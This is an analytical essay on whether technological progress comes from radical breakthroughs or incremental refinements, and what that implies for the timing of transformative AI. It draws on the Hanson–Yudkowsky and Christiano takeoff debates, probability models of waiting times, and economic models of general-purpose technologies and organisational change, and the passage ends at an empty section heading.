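# Radical and incremental change in technological progress, and the timing of transformative AI

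## What counts as radical, incremental and system-wide change

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, partly because they disagree about how technology advances in general. If progress depends on rare, large changes, transformative AI may require one or two discoveries whose timing nobody can predict, and it could come with little warning. If progress is the sum of many small refinements, recent trends are a better guide and there is more warning. A war, a sweeping institutional reform or the reorganisation of a whole industry might also bring the date closer by removing obstacles, or push it back by breaking up the teams and firms that do the work.

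The argument took its modern form in the 1930s. Seabury Gilfillan, an American sociologist who had written a history of the ship, held that an invention is "an evolution, rather than a series of creations". Nobody invented the steamship, on his account; people had been inventing it for centuries and still were. The economist Joseph Schumpeter stressed the "jerks or jumps" that disrupt the even flow of business. Ballandonne (2017), in *On Geniuses and Heroes*, went through their books and letters and found the two men closer than that sounds. Schumpeter told Gilfillan in 1935 that innovation was like lightning: the charge accumulates continuously and discharges all at once. Gilfillan wanted to know what causes inventions, Schumpeter what they do to economic life, and Schumpeter thought that both descriptions could fit the same events, as when the electrification of households looks abrupt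 to single firms and smooth in the long view. (Gilfillan also drew up for him a list of the 500 socially most important inventions since 1782. It never appeared in print, and Gilfillan later suggested that this was perhaps because it did not support Schumpeter's theory of business cycles.)

The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher held a view closer to Gilfillan's. In *Technical Change and Capital Formation* (1955), he called acts of insight "numerous, pervasive, and of very small magnitudes", and he thought it naive to look for a single inventor behind each machine. One of his cases is Frank Sprague's electric trolley system in Richmond, Virginia. Sprague had the main inventions before he signed the contract, but mechanical problems made him miss the deadline. Even after a successful demonstration, the system needed a series of further inventions to reach full efficiency, which most histories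 leave out. The economist Rupert Maclaurin answered Usher with case studies of technological discontinuities, chosen to show what he called "the pulsating character of innovation".

### Four meanings of "radical"

Some of the disagreement over radical and incremental change arises because people use "radical" in different ways. They call a change radical when it rests on a new principle, brings a large gain in one step, makes a measured trend jump, or rearranges a whole system. A technology can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

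*The structure of invention* (2007), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, argues that every technology exploits some effect through a central idea, its base principle, and that a radically novel technology achieves its purpose through a different base principle from the one used before. In the 1930s, for example, people detected approaching aircraft by listening for their sound, whereas radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. By this test, James Watt's steam engine was an improvement and not an invention, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine. Arthur adds that Watt's case shows improvements can matter more economically than inventions. The term *radical innovation* is best kept for an advance that replaces the principle of the existing design, whatever the size of its initial gain. An *incremental innovation* is then a refinement within an existing design.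 Whether an innovation counts as radical also depends on the level at which one looks, since Arthur's technologies consist of parts that are themselves technologies, each with its own principle. The turbojet was a radical innovation in engines but a new component of the aeroplane, which still flew by means of fixed wings.

How much a step gains is a separate question. Bergal (2019) reports a conversation in which the economist Robin Hanson uses the term *lumpiness* for how far AI will advance through a few big improvements rather than a steady series of small ones. New principles often bring only small gains at first. Perez (2009), in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, observes that radical innovations enter the market in a fairly primitive version. Small improvements follow, slowly while the design is still open, fast once one design dominates, and slowly again at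 maturity. Much of the gain from a new principle therefore comes well after it is introduced.

A jump in a trend is different again, because its size depends on how fast the field was already moving. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), AI Impacts calls an advance a *discontinuity* when it pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict, and counts its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a measure has grown by a steady fraction g each year and one advance multiplies it by G, that advance is worth ln G / ln(1 + g) years. A doubling is worth about two years in a field that improves by 40% a year, and about 35 years in a field that improves by 2%. In one record of chess programs' strength, AI Impacts found a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. The group excludes the first appearance of a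 thing, because any increase from zero is infinite in relative terms. It also relies on judgment to decide how the earlier trend would have continued, so two careful people could disagree about whether a given jump happened.

A *system-wide change* produces its benefits only when many interdependent parts around the technology change together. Television, one of Perez's examples, brought with it makers of receivers and broadcasting equipment, repair and distribution services, and a different advertising trade. Perez groups such clusters into technological revolutions and counts five since 1771. The latest began in 1971 with Intel's microprocessor, whose early uses included calculators and games. Changes on this scale usually also require *institutional change*, meaning change in the rules and organisations under which people research, invest, produce and trade. But institutions can also change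 without a new device. Schumpeter's five kinds of "new combination" in *The Theory of Economic Development* include the making or breaking of a monopoly, alongside new goods, new methods of production, new markets and new sources of supply.

A hypothetical example shows how these meanings differ. Suppose that all refrigerators work by compressing a gas, and that the best model becomes 3% more efficient each year. A firm then introduces a refrigerator that cools with magnets. It starts out as efficient as the best compressor model and improves by 4% a year through small refinements, so after twenty years it is about a fifth more efficient than its rival. Although the cooling principle is new, a chart of the best refrigerator on sale would show a slight bend and no jump, because each improvement was small. Now suppose instead that a compressor maker finds an insulating foam that doubles efficiency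 overnight. That is a discontinuity equal to about 23 years of progress at the previous rate, achieved without a new cooling principle. If either machine let households take just one food delivery a month, shops, lorries and hygiene rules would all have to change, and a chart of efficiency would not show those changes.

### Three claims about progress

With the meanings separated, the competing positions come down to three claims:

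- (a) Nearly all progress comes from small changes. Add up the improvement in a technology over decades, and no handful of steps accounts for much of it.
- (b) Disruption of whole systems or of institutions slows progress, at least for a time.
- (c) Decisive progress comes from rare radical changes, and these include radical reform of institutions.

Hanson asserts the first claim for innovation in general, including AI, though in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* he grants exceptions such as nuclear weapons. The third claim goes back to Schumpeter. He wrote that small steps may turn a little shop into a department store, but that however many mail coaches you add, "you will never get a railway thereby". In general, new firms build the railways, not the owners of stagecoaches. His later text *Creative Destruction* describes the path from the mail coach to the airplane, and the path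 from the charcoal furnace to the modern one, each as "a history of revolutions".

However, Schumpeter's work supports (c) less than it seems to. He *defined* economic development as discontinuous change and set growth by small steps aside as mere adaptation. He also said that he framed the problem this way more because the framing was fruitful than because economies had in fact changed by jumps. His theory can explain how such changes work once they occur, but showing that they supply most of the progress requires measurements.

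People often hold claims (a) and (b) together, but evidence that steps are small is not evidence that upheaval is harmful. Someone who thinks that progress consists of many small refinements will naturally worry about anything that scatters the people who make them. That worry assumes that refinement depends on continuity, which could be false, since engineers might carry their know-how from a failed firm to a new one with little loss. A person could also reject (a), believing that only breakthroughs matter, and still accept (b) because breakthroughs take years of undisturbed work.

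Disruption can also slow progress at first and produce decisive progress later. If a drastic reform cuts an economy's growth from 2% a year to 0.5% for ten years, then raises it to 3% from then on, the economy will be poorer than it would have been without the reform until about year 25, and richer after that. An observer in year ten would conclude that upheaval slows progress, while one in year forty would conclude that radical reform made the country rich. If transformative AI is fifteen years away or less, such a reform would delay it, even though the reform eventually makes the economy richer.

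(a) and (c) conflict more sharply, at least if both are about the share of the total gain that comes from a few steps. Some of the conflict comes from different ways of assigning credit. If each gain from the locomotive is credited to the step that delivered it, the refinements get nearly all the credit. But every refinement depended on there being a locomotive to refine, so the first builders get nearly all of it if the gains are credited to the step that made the others possible. Which way of counting matters for AI depends on what is still missing. If present designs can reach transformative AI with enough refinement, the past pace of refinement is a reasonable guide to when it will arrive. That pace is little help in predicting the date if someone first has to find a new principle.

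### Two definitions of transformative AI

The date also depends on what counts as arrival. The definition of transformative AI by its effect comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the phrase imagined something far too small. To show the scale, his *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars, and also larger than those of the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. Other writers use "transformative" more loosely, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels of societal transformation. Anyone who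 dates transformative AI by its economic effect has to wait for that effect to appear, for instance as years of productivity growth at several times the historical rate.

A definition by capability depends only on what the AI can do. Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, wrote a more detailed definition in 2016. Its opening, reproduced in LessWrong's *Transformative AI*, describes AI able to perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing another technology. The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, start from a similar idea, the "country of geniuses in a data center" described by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. They interpret this as millions of systems, each at least as able as the most brilliant people in nearly every kind of mental work and running 10 to 100 times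 as fast as a human.

*Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use after its invention, comes between the capability and the effect. Schumpeter placed innovation, the first commercial introduction, between invention and diffusion. Godin (2013), in *Invention Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation*, traces the simpler sequence of invention then diffusion to anthropologists who were trying to settle a controversy over how cultures change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply this sequence to AI and argue that the stages run on different timescales, with economic and social transformation taking decades. In Narayanan's slides on the same argument, large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on them, and individuals making simple apps with AI are the early adopters.

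The capability date and the economic date can be far apart. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy compares the gap to the industrial revolution, whose eventual impact may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, although most of it had not yet happened. Agrawal and colleagues describe a smaller gap inside firms, where managers at first underuse abundant genius because they have designed most workflows to run without solving hard problems. Small steps in research therefore mainly affect the capability date, while upheaval in firms and institutions mainly affects the economic date, unless that upheaval also cuts off the money and computing power that research needs.

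Extreme AI capability also doesn't have to come before broad economic change. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) contrasts two paths. In the first, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and improves very fast. Extreme capability then arrives in an economy much like today's. In the second, AI systems that still need human researchers working alongside them drive growth across many sectors, and large numbers of people lose their jobs, before the intelligence explosion begins.

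## Theory: how the size of steps affects when a goal is reached

If reaching a goal takes many small steps, good luck on some of them offsets bad luck on others, and the total time stays close to its average. If the goal depends on a single discovery, it could be reached next year or in five centuries. Robin Hanson combines this difference with claim (a), that nearly all progress comes from small changes, to argue that transformative AI is unlikely to arrive early and without warning.

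### Hanson's argument

Hanson laid the argument out in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He doesn't number his premises, but they come to this:

1. Most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements.
2. AI is no exception.
3. AI may be halfway to human level, but it is not almost there.
4. So the arrival date varies little around its average, and an early surprise is unlikely.

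He supports the first premise with the general literature on innovation, the distribution of citations among academic papers, and a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800. The locomotive record has some jumps, but even the biggest are a small part of the total improvement. He also argues that a big idea usually needs many small matching ones before it works, so its benefits arrive gradually.

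Hanson's second premise is that a mind is a large collection of tools, so improving one of them improves the mind only slightly. He compares minds to schools, firms and nations, where he says most of the value of what people know lies in specific tools and little of it in the most general ones. He thinks people expect otherwise because they picture intelligence as something academic, and so assume that about five things in the mathematician John von Neumann's mind were better, rather than 100,000. Anyone who expects a few huge discoveries has to believe that intelligence is simple underneath, with something like ten pieces rather than 100,000.

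For the third premise, he relies on people who have worked in AI for decades. When AlphaGo beat top players at the board game Go, a veteran could list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most problems, while a newcomer might have concluded that AI had nearly reached its goal.

Hanson illustrates the conclusion with a mean wait of two centuries for human-level AI. If it came all at once, each year would carry a 1-in-200 chance of its arrival, which he calls high enough that people should probably do something now. If progress isn't lumpy, it would take about two centuries, give or take 10%. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), he argues that early work on AI risk is worth much less if "foom" is improbable. Foom is a scenario in which one small AI project outgrows the rest of the world within hours to months.

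### A model of the waiting time

Suppose a goal needs k steps, one after another, and researchers always have the same chance per year of completing the current step. If the whole sequence takes T years on average, each step takes T/k years on average. The time each step takes follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The steps are independent, so their variances add up to k × (T/k)² = T²/k. The standard deviation of the total time is therefore T/√k.

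If T is 200 years, the standard deviation is 200 years for one step, 63 years for ten and 20 years for a hundred. Hanson's "10% less or 10% more" therefore corresponds to about a hundred equal steps, since 20 years is 10% of 200.

The chance of an early arrival depends on how many steps remain. In the next t years, researchers would complete a number of steps that follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = kt/T, and the goal arrives if that number reaches the number remaining, r:

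P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(r−1)/(r−1)!)

For ten steps, a period of ten years and T = 200, λ is 0.5.

| Position | Average time left | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One step, not yet taken | 200 years | 4.9% |
| Ten steps, none taken | 200 years | about 1 in 6 billion |
| Ten steps, five taken | 100 years | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Ten steps, eight taken | 40 years | 9% |
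| Ten steps, nine taken | 20 years | 39% |

The first two rows support Hanson's argument. The average wait is the same in both, but dividing the work into ten steps makes an early arrival practically impossible. In the last row the steps are just as small, yet the goal is eight times as likely to arrive within ten years as in the one-step case. His conclusion therefore depends on the third premise as much as on the first. Someone who accepts his claims about step size but thinks only one or two steps remain should expect AI soon.

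Now suppose that nobody knows how many of the ten steps remain, and that every number from one to ten is equally likely. Averaging the ten probabilities gives 5%, almost exactly the chance in the one-step case. In general, if every position is equally likely, the chance of arrival over a short period is t/T however many steps there are. Small steps protect against surprise only if someone can tell roughly how far along the work is. Hanson accepts that people with no idea how close they were would be back to a fairly random date. The argument therefore depends heavily on the judgment that AI is about halfway, which no general theory of innovation can supply.

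Small steps give more warning if people can see them. If the goal depends on one missing discovery, an observer learns nothing from fifty years of failure, because the expected remaining wait is still 200 years. With ten visible steps, each completed step shortens the expected remaining wait by twenty years.

The model also assumes that the steps come in sequence. If researchers can work on all ten at once and need every one, they reach the goal when the last step is finished. For the same average time to the goal, the standard deviation is then 85 years instead of 63.

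Uncertainty about the pace of work weakens the argument more. Suppose that the average total time is either 100 or 300 years, with equal odds, because nobody knows how much money and talent the field will attract. The mean is still 200 years, but the standard deviation never falls below 100 years, however finely one divides the work, because luck on individual steps averages out while a mistake about the speed of all of them doesn't. The effect of anything that speeds up every remaining step, such as AI systems that take over part of the research, doesn't average out either.

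### Why a whole system improves more steadily than its parts

Hanson's case for small steps also depends on how broad a field AI covers. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he grants that change is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but argues that lumpy local changes add up to smoother change over a wider area. "Mental tasks" is a broader category than energy or transport, so he would expect progress across it to be smoother still.

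This follows from the same averaging as before. A hypothetical machine has 100 equally important parts. Each year, each part independently has a one-in-twenty chance of an improvement that raises its contribution by 40%, and otherwise stays the same. Although each part improves only in occasional jumps, the machine as a whole gains 2% in an average year, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. In general, if the yearly gain of one part has standard deviation σ, the average gain of n independent parts has standard deviation σ/√n.

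Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that world GDP, the broadest measure, changes smoothly, but he draws the opposite lesson. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a long written exchange from September 2021, he describes world GDP as the sum of more little things than almost anything else, with so many bottlenecks that a jump in one component hardly moves the total. He therefore expects AI to have little effect on GDP until it is powerful enough to bypass the existing economy altogether. If he is right, smooth GDP growth would give no warning that such AI was close.

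Averaging smooths progress this much only if the parts improve independently. That condition is doubtful for AI, because better training methods for neural networks can raise performance at translation, programming and mathematics together. If the yearly gains of any two parts have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With a correlation of just 0.25, the standard deviation of the machine's yearly gain is 4.4 percentage points instead of 0.9, and adding more parts barely reduces it. The breadth of "mental tasks" therefore smooths progress much less if one method serves them all than if each task needs its own tools.

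Steps of very unequal size cause a different problem, because a few of them can supply much of the total gain. Suppose step sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of steps larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). A higher α makes large steps rarer. When α is greater than 1, the largest fraction p of the steps supplies a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total gain. At α = 3, the top 1% of steps supply about 5% of the gain. At α = 1.16, the value at which the top fifth supply four fifths of the gain, the top 1% supply about 53%.

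Most steps are small in both cases. At exponent 1.16, nine steps in ten are smaller than average. So if the observation that innovation consists mostly of little things is a count of innovations, it is consistent both with steady accumulation and with a few breakthroughs accounting for half of all progress. Hanson's claim, however, is about value as well as numbers. He also says that the value of tools follows a power law, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, but his conclusion depends on the exponent, which he doesn't give.

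Heavy tails also make averaging less effective. When α is 2 or less, the variance of a single step is infinite and the σ/√n rule no longer applies. Taking a hundred times as many steps cuts the relative variation to a tenth if the variance is finite, but only to about half if α is 1.16. If transformative AI lies a fixed distance away, a field with such heavy-tailed steps might advance slowly for decades and then cover much of the remaining distance in a single step.

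### A few deep insights or a great deal of content

The best-known challenge to Hanson's second premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, an early centre of work on the risks of superhuman AI. They argued on a shared blog in 2008 and again in person at a trading firm, as recorded in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*. In the recorded debate, Yudkowsky used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight. Comparing what cognitive science understood with what it didn't, he guessed that about ten more insights of that size were missing: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He admitted that this was one of the parts of his case that relied more on intuition.

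His main evidence came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split only about five million years ago, too recently for evolution to have built much complex new machinery, and their brains have almost exactly the same areas. Yet chimpanzees play no part in the economy or in science. He took this to show that a small change in design had opened up an enormous range of abilities. He added that the whole human body develops from about 30,000 genes, so the brain's design can't involve a thousand separate deep principles.

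Hanson answered that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, meaning its large stock of knowledge, routines and strategies, and much less from its architecture. He used New York as an analogy. If someone built a city in the desert with better roads, subways and pipes, few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the people in it doing specific things. He argued that humans overtook chimpanzees by crossing a threshold in the ability to pass on culture, and that modest improvements in imitation and speech could explain this. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees know things that humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but that there is still no field of science in which having more relevant content lets chimpanzees do better than humans.

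According to Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), the first humans, the first farmers and the first industrial societies gained little at once, but their growth rate rose. Hanson infers that each of these changes was above all a better way of spreading innovations. This is a large concession from a defender of small steps. He had said in the debate that at each transition the world economy began, within a very short time, to grow a hundred or more times faster. His account of steady accumulation describes progress between such transitions and gives no way to predict when the next one will come.

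Later in the debate, Yudkowsky said that "one or two" insights would be enough, but he was talking about how many architectural advantages a machine would need to outcompete everyone else, not revising his estimate of ten. In the waiting-time model, that estimate leads to a moderate position. The standard deviation of the wait is about a third of the mean, an early surprise is very unlikely at the start, and the danger is concentrated near the end. Ten insights would take two centuries in total at twenty years each, or three decades at three years each.

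Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing that their dispute was partly about words. Hanson said that if the improvements to a mind were a million little pieces, he would call them content, while Yudkowsky might call them architecture. But a mind can need a million pieces of content without needing a million research advances. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that would absorb human knowledge from the internet, and large language models have since acquired much of their content by training on an enormous quantity of human writing. Where a general method can do this, one research advance supplies many small pieces of knowledge at once, so Hanson could be right about what a mind contains but wrong about how gradually machines will acquire it.

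### Crowded fields and thresholds

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also expects AI progress to be gradual, but his argument doesn't require intelligence to be made of many parts. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version will already transform the world. He reasons that in a competitive, well-funded field, an easy change that made a product ten times better would be worth a fortune, so somebody would already have made it. The many improvements that remain are smaller or harder.

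Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output currently grows by nearly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so if Christiano is right, the world would see an extraordinary boom before growth became even faster.

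Gradual progress does not imply that a goal will be reached late. More people and money make progress smoother, because each year's gain is then the sum of more discoveries, but they also make those discoveries happen sooner. Christiano describes a gradual transition as one in which AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky calls that phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a gradual transition usually put the largest effects further from the present than he does.

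Chimpanzees are also an awkward case for Christiano, who answers that evolution was not selecting them for science or technology. Alexander compares this to a company that makes good products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap, but only because the owner had ignored an obvious gain for years. Christiano expects that AI companies will not overlook gains like that. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky counters that evolution's aims don't matter. He argues that adding a few genes to a chimpanzee produced something far more general, so there are places in the space of possible designs where you "move a bump and get a lump of capability".

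The game of Go is a test of the idea of crowding. Christiano said in the September exchange that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of playing strength based on the handicap given to weaker players. As he worked through the figures for AlphaGo and its successor, he raised his estimate of how far ahead of schedule they were from about six years to about ten. He attributed the speed of the advance to how little people had invested in Go before. That fits his theory, but one can usually find a sense in which a surprising winner was working in an uncrowded field. In 1903, for example, many people were trying to fly, but only a few were building powered aeroplanes. For the theory to predict anything, its defenders have to say beforehand which field counts.

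Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that gradual progress in a design need not produce gradual effects. He argues that a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights may have nothing like 95% of the final system's ability, let alone its impact. An almost critical nuclear pile existed only an hour before the critical one. DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods of determining protein shapes. Alexander illustrates the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from about 5 to 15 in a year, but everything changes when it goes from about 66 to 200, even though the rate of improvement is the same.

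A threshold like this reduces warning without making the date random. Someone who had the right measure and knew where the threshold lay could predict the year from the trend. But people usually identify the right measure only after the threshold has been crossed.

Christiano doubts that thresholds often work this way for important technologies. He thinks new inventions start small and become more like industries as they grow, with many competitors and predictable improvement. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered economically, which is also why so few people were working on it. Yudkowsky thinks of AI as a single invention, like that aeroplane. Christiano and colleagues repeatedly discussed this contrast without resolving it. The two views differed in degree, since Christiano himself gave a fast transition about a one in three chance.

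The disagreement is sharpest over AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky expects that a system able to redesign itself will far surpass its precursors. Christiano replies that a system mediocre at improving itself will come first and will speed up research before a great one arrives. If he is right, each remaining step will take less time than the one before, and forecasters who extrapolate from the earlier pace will predict too late a date, even though no step is large.

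### Separate designs and accumulated improvements

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, bases his case against gradualism on how people search for inventions. He argues that small changes can add up to something entirely new only where a common material connects all the possibilities and every intermediate stage is useful. In evolution that material is the genome, and in neural network training it is the network's adjustable numbers. Technology has no such material, and nobody arrived at the aeroplane by adjusting carriages or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. By the same reasoning, refining today's systems may not lead to the design that produces transformative AI.

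Ruthenis's critics replied that progress can be continuous even if designs are not, as long as a technology has many independent sources of improvement and each improvement is small once the easy gains are gone. In one public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 21 innovations cut the training time fifteenfold, an average speedup of about 14% each. The critics also disputed his main example from AI, the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), because several of its ingredients already existed.

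Ruthenis withdrew the claim that nothing connects one technology to another, since human ideas can perhaps serve as the common material. But he still held that the best technology for a purpose is often replaced by one that did not develop from it. Cars, for example, replaced horses but developed in small steps from earlier machines. His critics accepted this, and both sides could then explain why charts of performance rarely jump when such a replacement happens. As in Perez's account, a new design starts out primitive and takes over only once refinement has made it slightly better than the old one.

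Such a takeover can bring a date forward by many years without any jump in capability. If AI of the present design improves by 20% a year and must become 100 times as capable to be transformative, extrapolating the trend gives an arrival in 25 years. But if a rival design in a laboratory is now a tenth as capable and doubles in capability every year, it overtakes the present design after four and a half years and reaches the goal after ten. A chart of the best system's capability would show only a bend when the rival takes the lead, five and a half years before transformative AI arrives. Anyone following the rival from the start would have ten years' warning.

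## Theory: why system-wide change can slow progress

A rival design can take over quickly if everything around it can stay the same. But when a new engine also needs new fuel stations and mechanics, claim (b) predicts that progress will slow, at least for a time. People who could be producing or inventing build the missing pieces instead. Skills and routines suited to the old system lose value, existing parts no longer fit together, and people who stand to lose from the change may resist it.

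### Why output can fall at first

*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998), by the economists Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg, models how a new *general-purpose technology* can slow growth before raising it. Such a technology spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it, as steam power and electricity did. In the model, firms do better with the old technology until people have developed enough complementary inputs for the new one. The economy therefore moves in cycles of two phases. In the first, resources go into developing those inputs, and output grows slowly or falls. Growth picks up only in the second, once firms can switch to the new technology.

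In a simplified version, an economy has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year. A new general-purpose technology will raise output per worker by half, but only once somebody develops one essential component. Ten workers leave production to work on it, so output drops from 100 to 90. They succeed after ten years on average, everyone returns to production, and output rises to 150. The next general-purpose technology appears on average twenty years later. Output thus grows by half in each cycle of about thirty years, which is an average growth rate of ln 1.5 / 30, or 1.35% a year.

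Now suppose that twenty workers leave and finish in five years on average. Output falls by 20% instead of 10%, but long-run growth rises to 1.6% a year because each cycle is five years shorter. A deep slump in this model is a sign of intensive research. The model supports the claim that system-wide change lowers output for a time, but it gives no reason to avoid such change.

In this version the slump begins as soon as the technology arrives. In Aghion and Howitt's *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change* (1998), a long delay comes first, and productivity slows later, while adoption is accelerating. Steady productivity soon after an invention therefore doesn't show that the economy has escaped the slump. The slump is much deeper when many sectors reorganise at once. If ten equal sectors each take a tenth of their workers out of production, one sector after another, total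 output is never more than 1% below normal. If they all do it together, it falls by 10%. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's later paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt gradually, which produces a series of two-phase cycles and then a spell of sustained growth.

Part of the slump may also be measurement error. The ten workers in the example are producing something valuable, but national accounts often miss investment in new processes, business models and skills. *The Productivity J-Curve* shows how this makes productivity growth look too low in a technology's early years and too high later, when the investment pays off. A *productivity J-curve* is a fall in measured productivity after adoption, followed by a larger rise. If the accounts valued the research at what the ten workers could otherwise have produced, output in the example would stay at 100 throughout the first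 phase.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list further causes that theorists have proposed, such as old equipment and skills becoming obsolete faster, or buyers waiting for suppliers to improve the technology. They add that people also have to rethink how they define tasks and products. They complain that economists now count so many general-purpose technologies that "the concept may be getting out of hand". A theory about recurring cycles is harder to check against history if there are few genuine cases.

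### When the gain depends on every part

How long a firm is worse off depends heavily on whether it gains anything before the change is complete. Suppose a firm produces 100 a year and spends 10 a year for ten years building complements to a new technology, one each year. When all ten are in place, it will produce 50 a year more. In one version, the gain arrives only when the tenth complement is ready. In the other, each complement adds 5 a year from the year after the firm builds it. The table compares the firm's position in each version with what it would have been if the firm had changed nothing.

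| Year | All ten needed: that year | All ten needed: running total | Each adds 5: that year | Each adds 5: running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | −10 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| 3 | −10 | −30 | 0 | −15 |
| 5 | −10 | −50 | +10 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | −100 | +35 | +125 |
| 12 | +50 | 0 | +50 | +225 |

Spending and the eventual gain are the same in both cases. When the project needs all ten complements, the firm breaks even after year 12, its worst shortfall is 100, and the project looks like a complete failure until year 11. In the other case, the firm breaks even after year 5 and its worst shortfall is 15.

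It is also more fragile. *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) treats every element of a new idea as a potential bottleneck, because the idea works only if all of them do. If each of the ten complements independently has a 90% chance of working, all ten work only 35% of the time. The firm's expected gain is then about 17 a year, and it breaks even in expectation after year 16. Where the complements pay off separately, the same failure rate reduces the expected gain by a tenth and delays break-even by one year. According to the paper, semiconductor manufacturers cope by copying successful factories in full, in case some seemingly incidental decision turns out to be essential.

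*Bottlenecks* (2024) applies similar reasoning to the American economy. It suggests that productivity has grown slowly because innovation has been uneven. New products need several inputs to improve together, so better software and sensors can't produce a breakthrough in cars if other inputs lag.

Reliability matters in much the same way for AI. An AI system that gets each step of a task right 90% of the time completes ten steps without an error 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 90% of the time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the benefit of automating one step also depends on whether AI can take over the neighbouring steps, so large gains arrive only when the AI's quality passes a threshold.

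### Better predictions, worse coordination

A better tool can also harm an organisation by making one part of it less predictable to the others. *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models this with two decisions. In its running example, one person at a retailer decides what to recommend to a customer and another decides what to stock.

A recommendation that suits the customer is worth α to the retailer, and having the recommended item in stock is worth γ. If the two decisions depend closely on each other, getting both right together is worth β, which is more than α + γ. The number m, between 0 and 1, measures how *modular* the organisation is, meaning how far each decision pays off by itself. The payoff is

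R = m(α × suits + γ × in stock) + (1 − m) × β × suits × in stock

where "suits" and "in stock" are each 1 if true and 0 if not.

Without AI, nobody knows what a particular customer wants, so the first person recommends the bestseller to everyone. It suits the customer with probability ρ. The second person knows this and always stocks the bestseller, so the two decisions match without discussion. The expected payoff is m(ρα + γ) + (1 − m)ρβ.

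If an AI predicts perfectly what each customer wants, its recommendation always suits the customer. But the recommendation now varies, and the person in charge of stock can't see it. That person's best guess is still the bestseller, so the recommended item is in stock only with probability ρ. The payoff becomes m(α + ργ) + (1 − m)ρβ.

The difference between the two payoffs is m(1 − ρ)(α − γ). AI therefore helps only if a suitable recommendation is worth more than a matching stock decision. In a fully integrated organisation, where m is 0, perfect prediction adds nothing, because whenever the AI recommends something better than the bestseller, that item isn't in stock.

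In the third step, the two people can communicate. The first person sends a message whenever the recommendation differs from the bestseller, and each message reduces the payoff by c. Both decisions are then always right, and the payoff is m(α + γ) + (1 − m)β − (1 − ρ)c. For example, let α = 6, γ = 3, β = 12, ρ = 1/2 and c = 4.

| | Fully modular (m = 1) | Fully integrated (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 6 |
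| AI without messages | 7.5 | 6 |
| AI with messages | 7 | 10 |

The modular retailer gains from AI immediately, but it can never earn the payoff of 10 that the integrated retailer gets by combining AI with communication. AI can still hurt a modular retailer in some cases. If α is 3 and γ is 6, adopting AI without messages lowers its payoff from 7.5 to 6.

Agrawal and colleagues treat Amazon's online shop as fairly modular, because a customer may buy a second-best product if it is available and convenient. StitchFix, which chooses clothes and sends them to customers, is closer to the integrated case, since good stock control is no use if the customer returns them. The Book of the Month Club, founded in 1926, sent every subscriber the same book, and its choice was right so often that the club could integrate its decisions without any prediction.

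The model is deliberately simple. Both people want the same thing, messages are always clear, and setting up the means of communication requires nothing beyond the messages. It also covers only two decisions, which have one link between them, whereas a hundred decisions can have 4,950 links. So the model explains why reorganisation can be worth more than the new tool alone, but it can't be used to estimate how long a large organisation would take to reorganise.

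### Changing how the parts fit together

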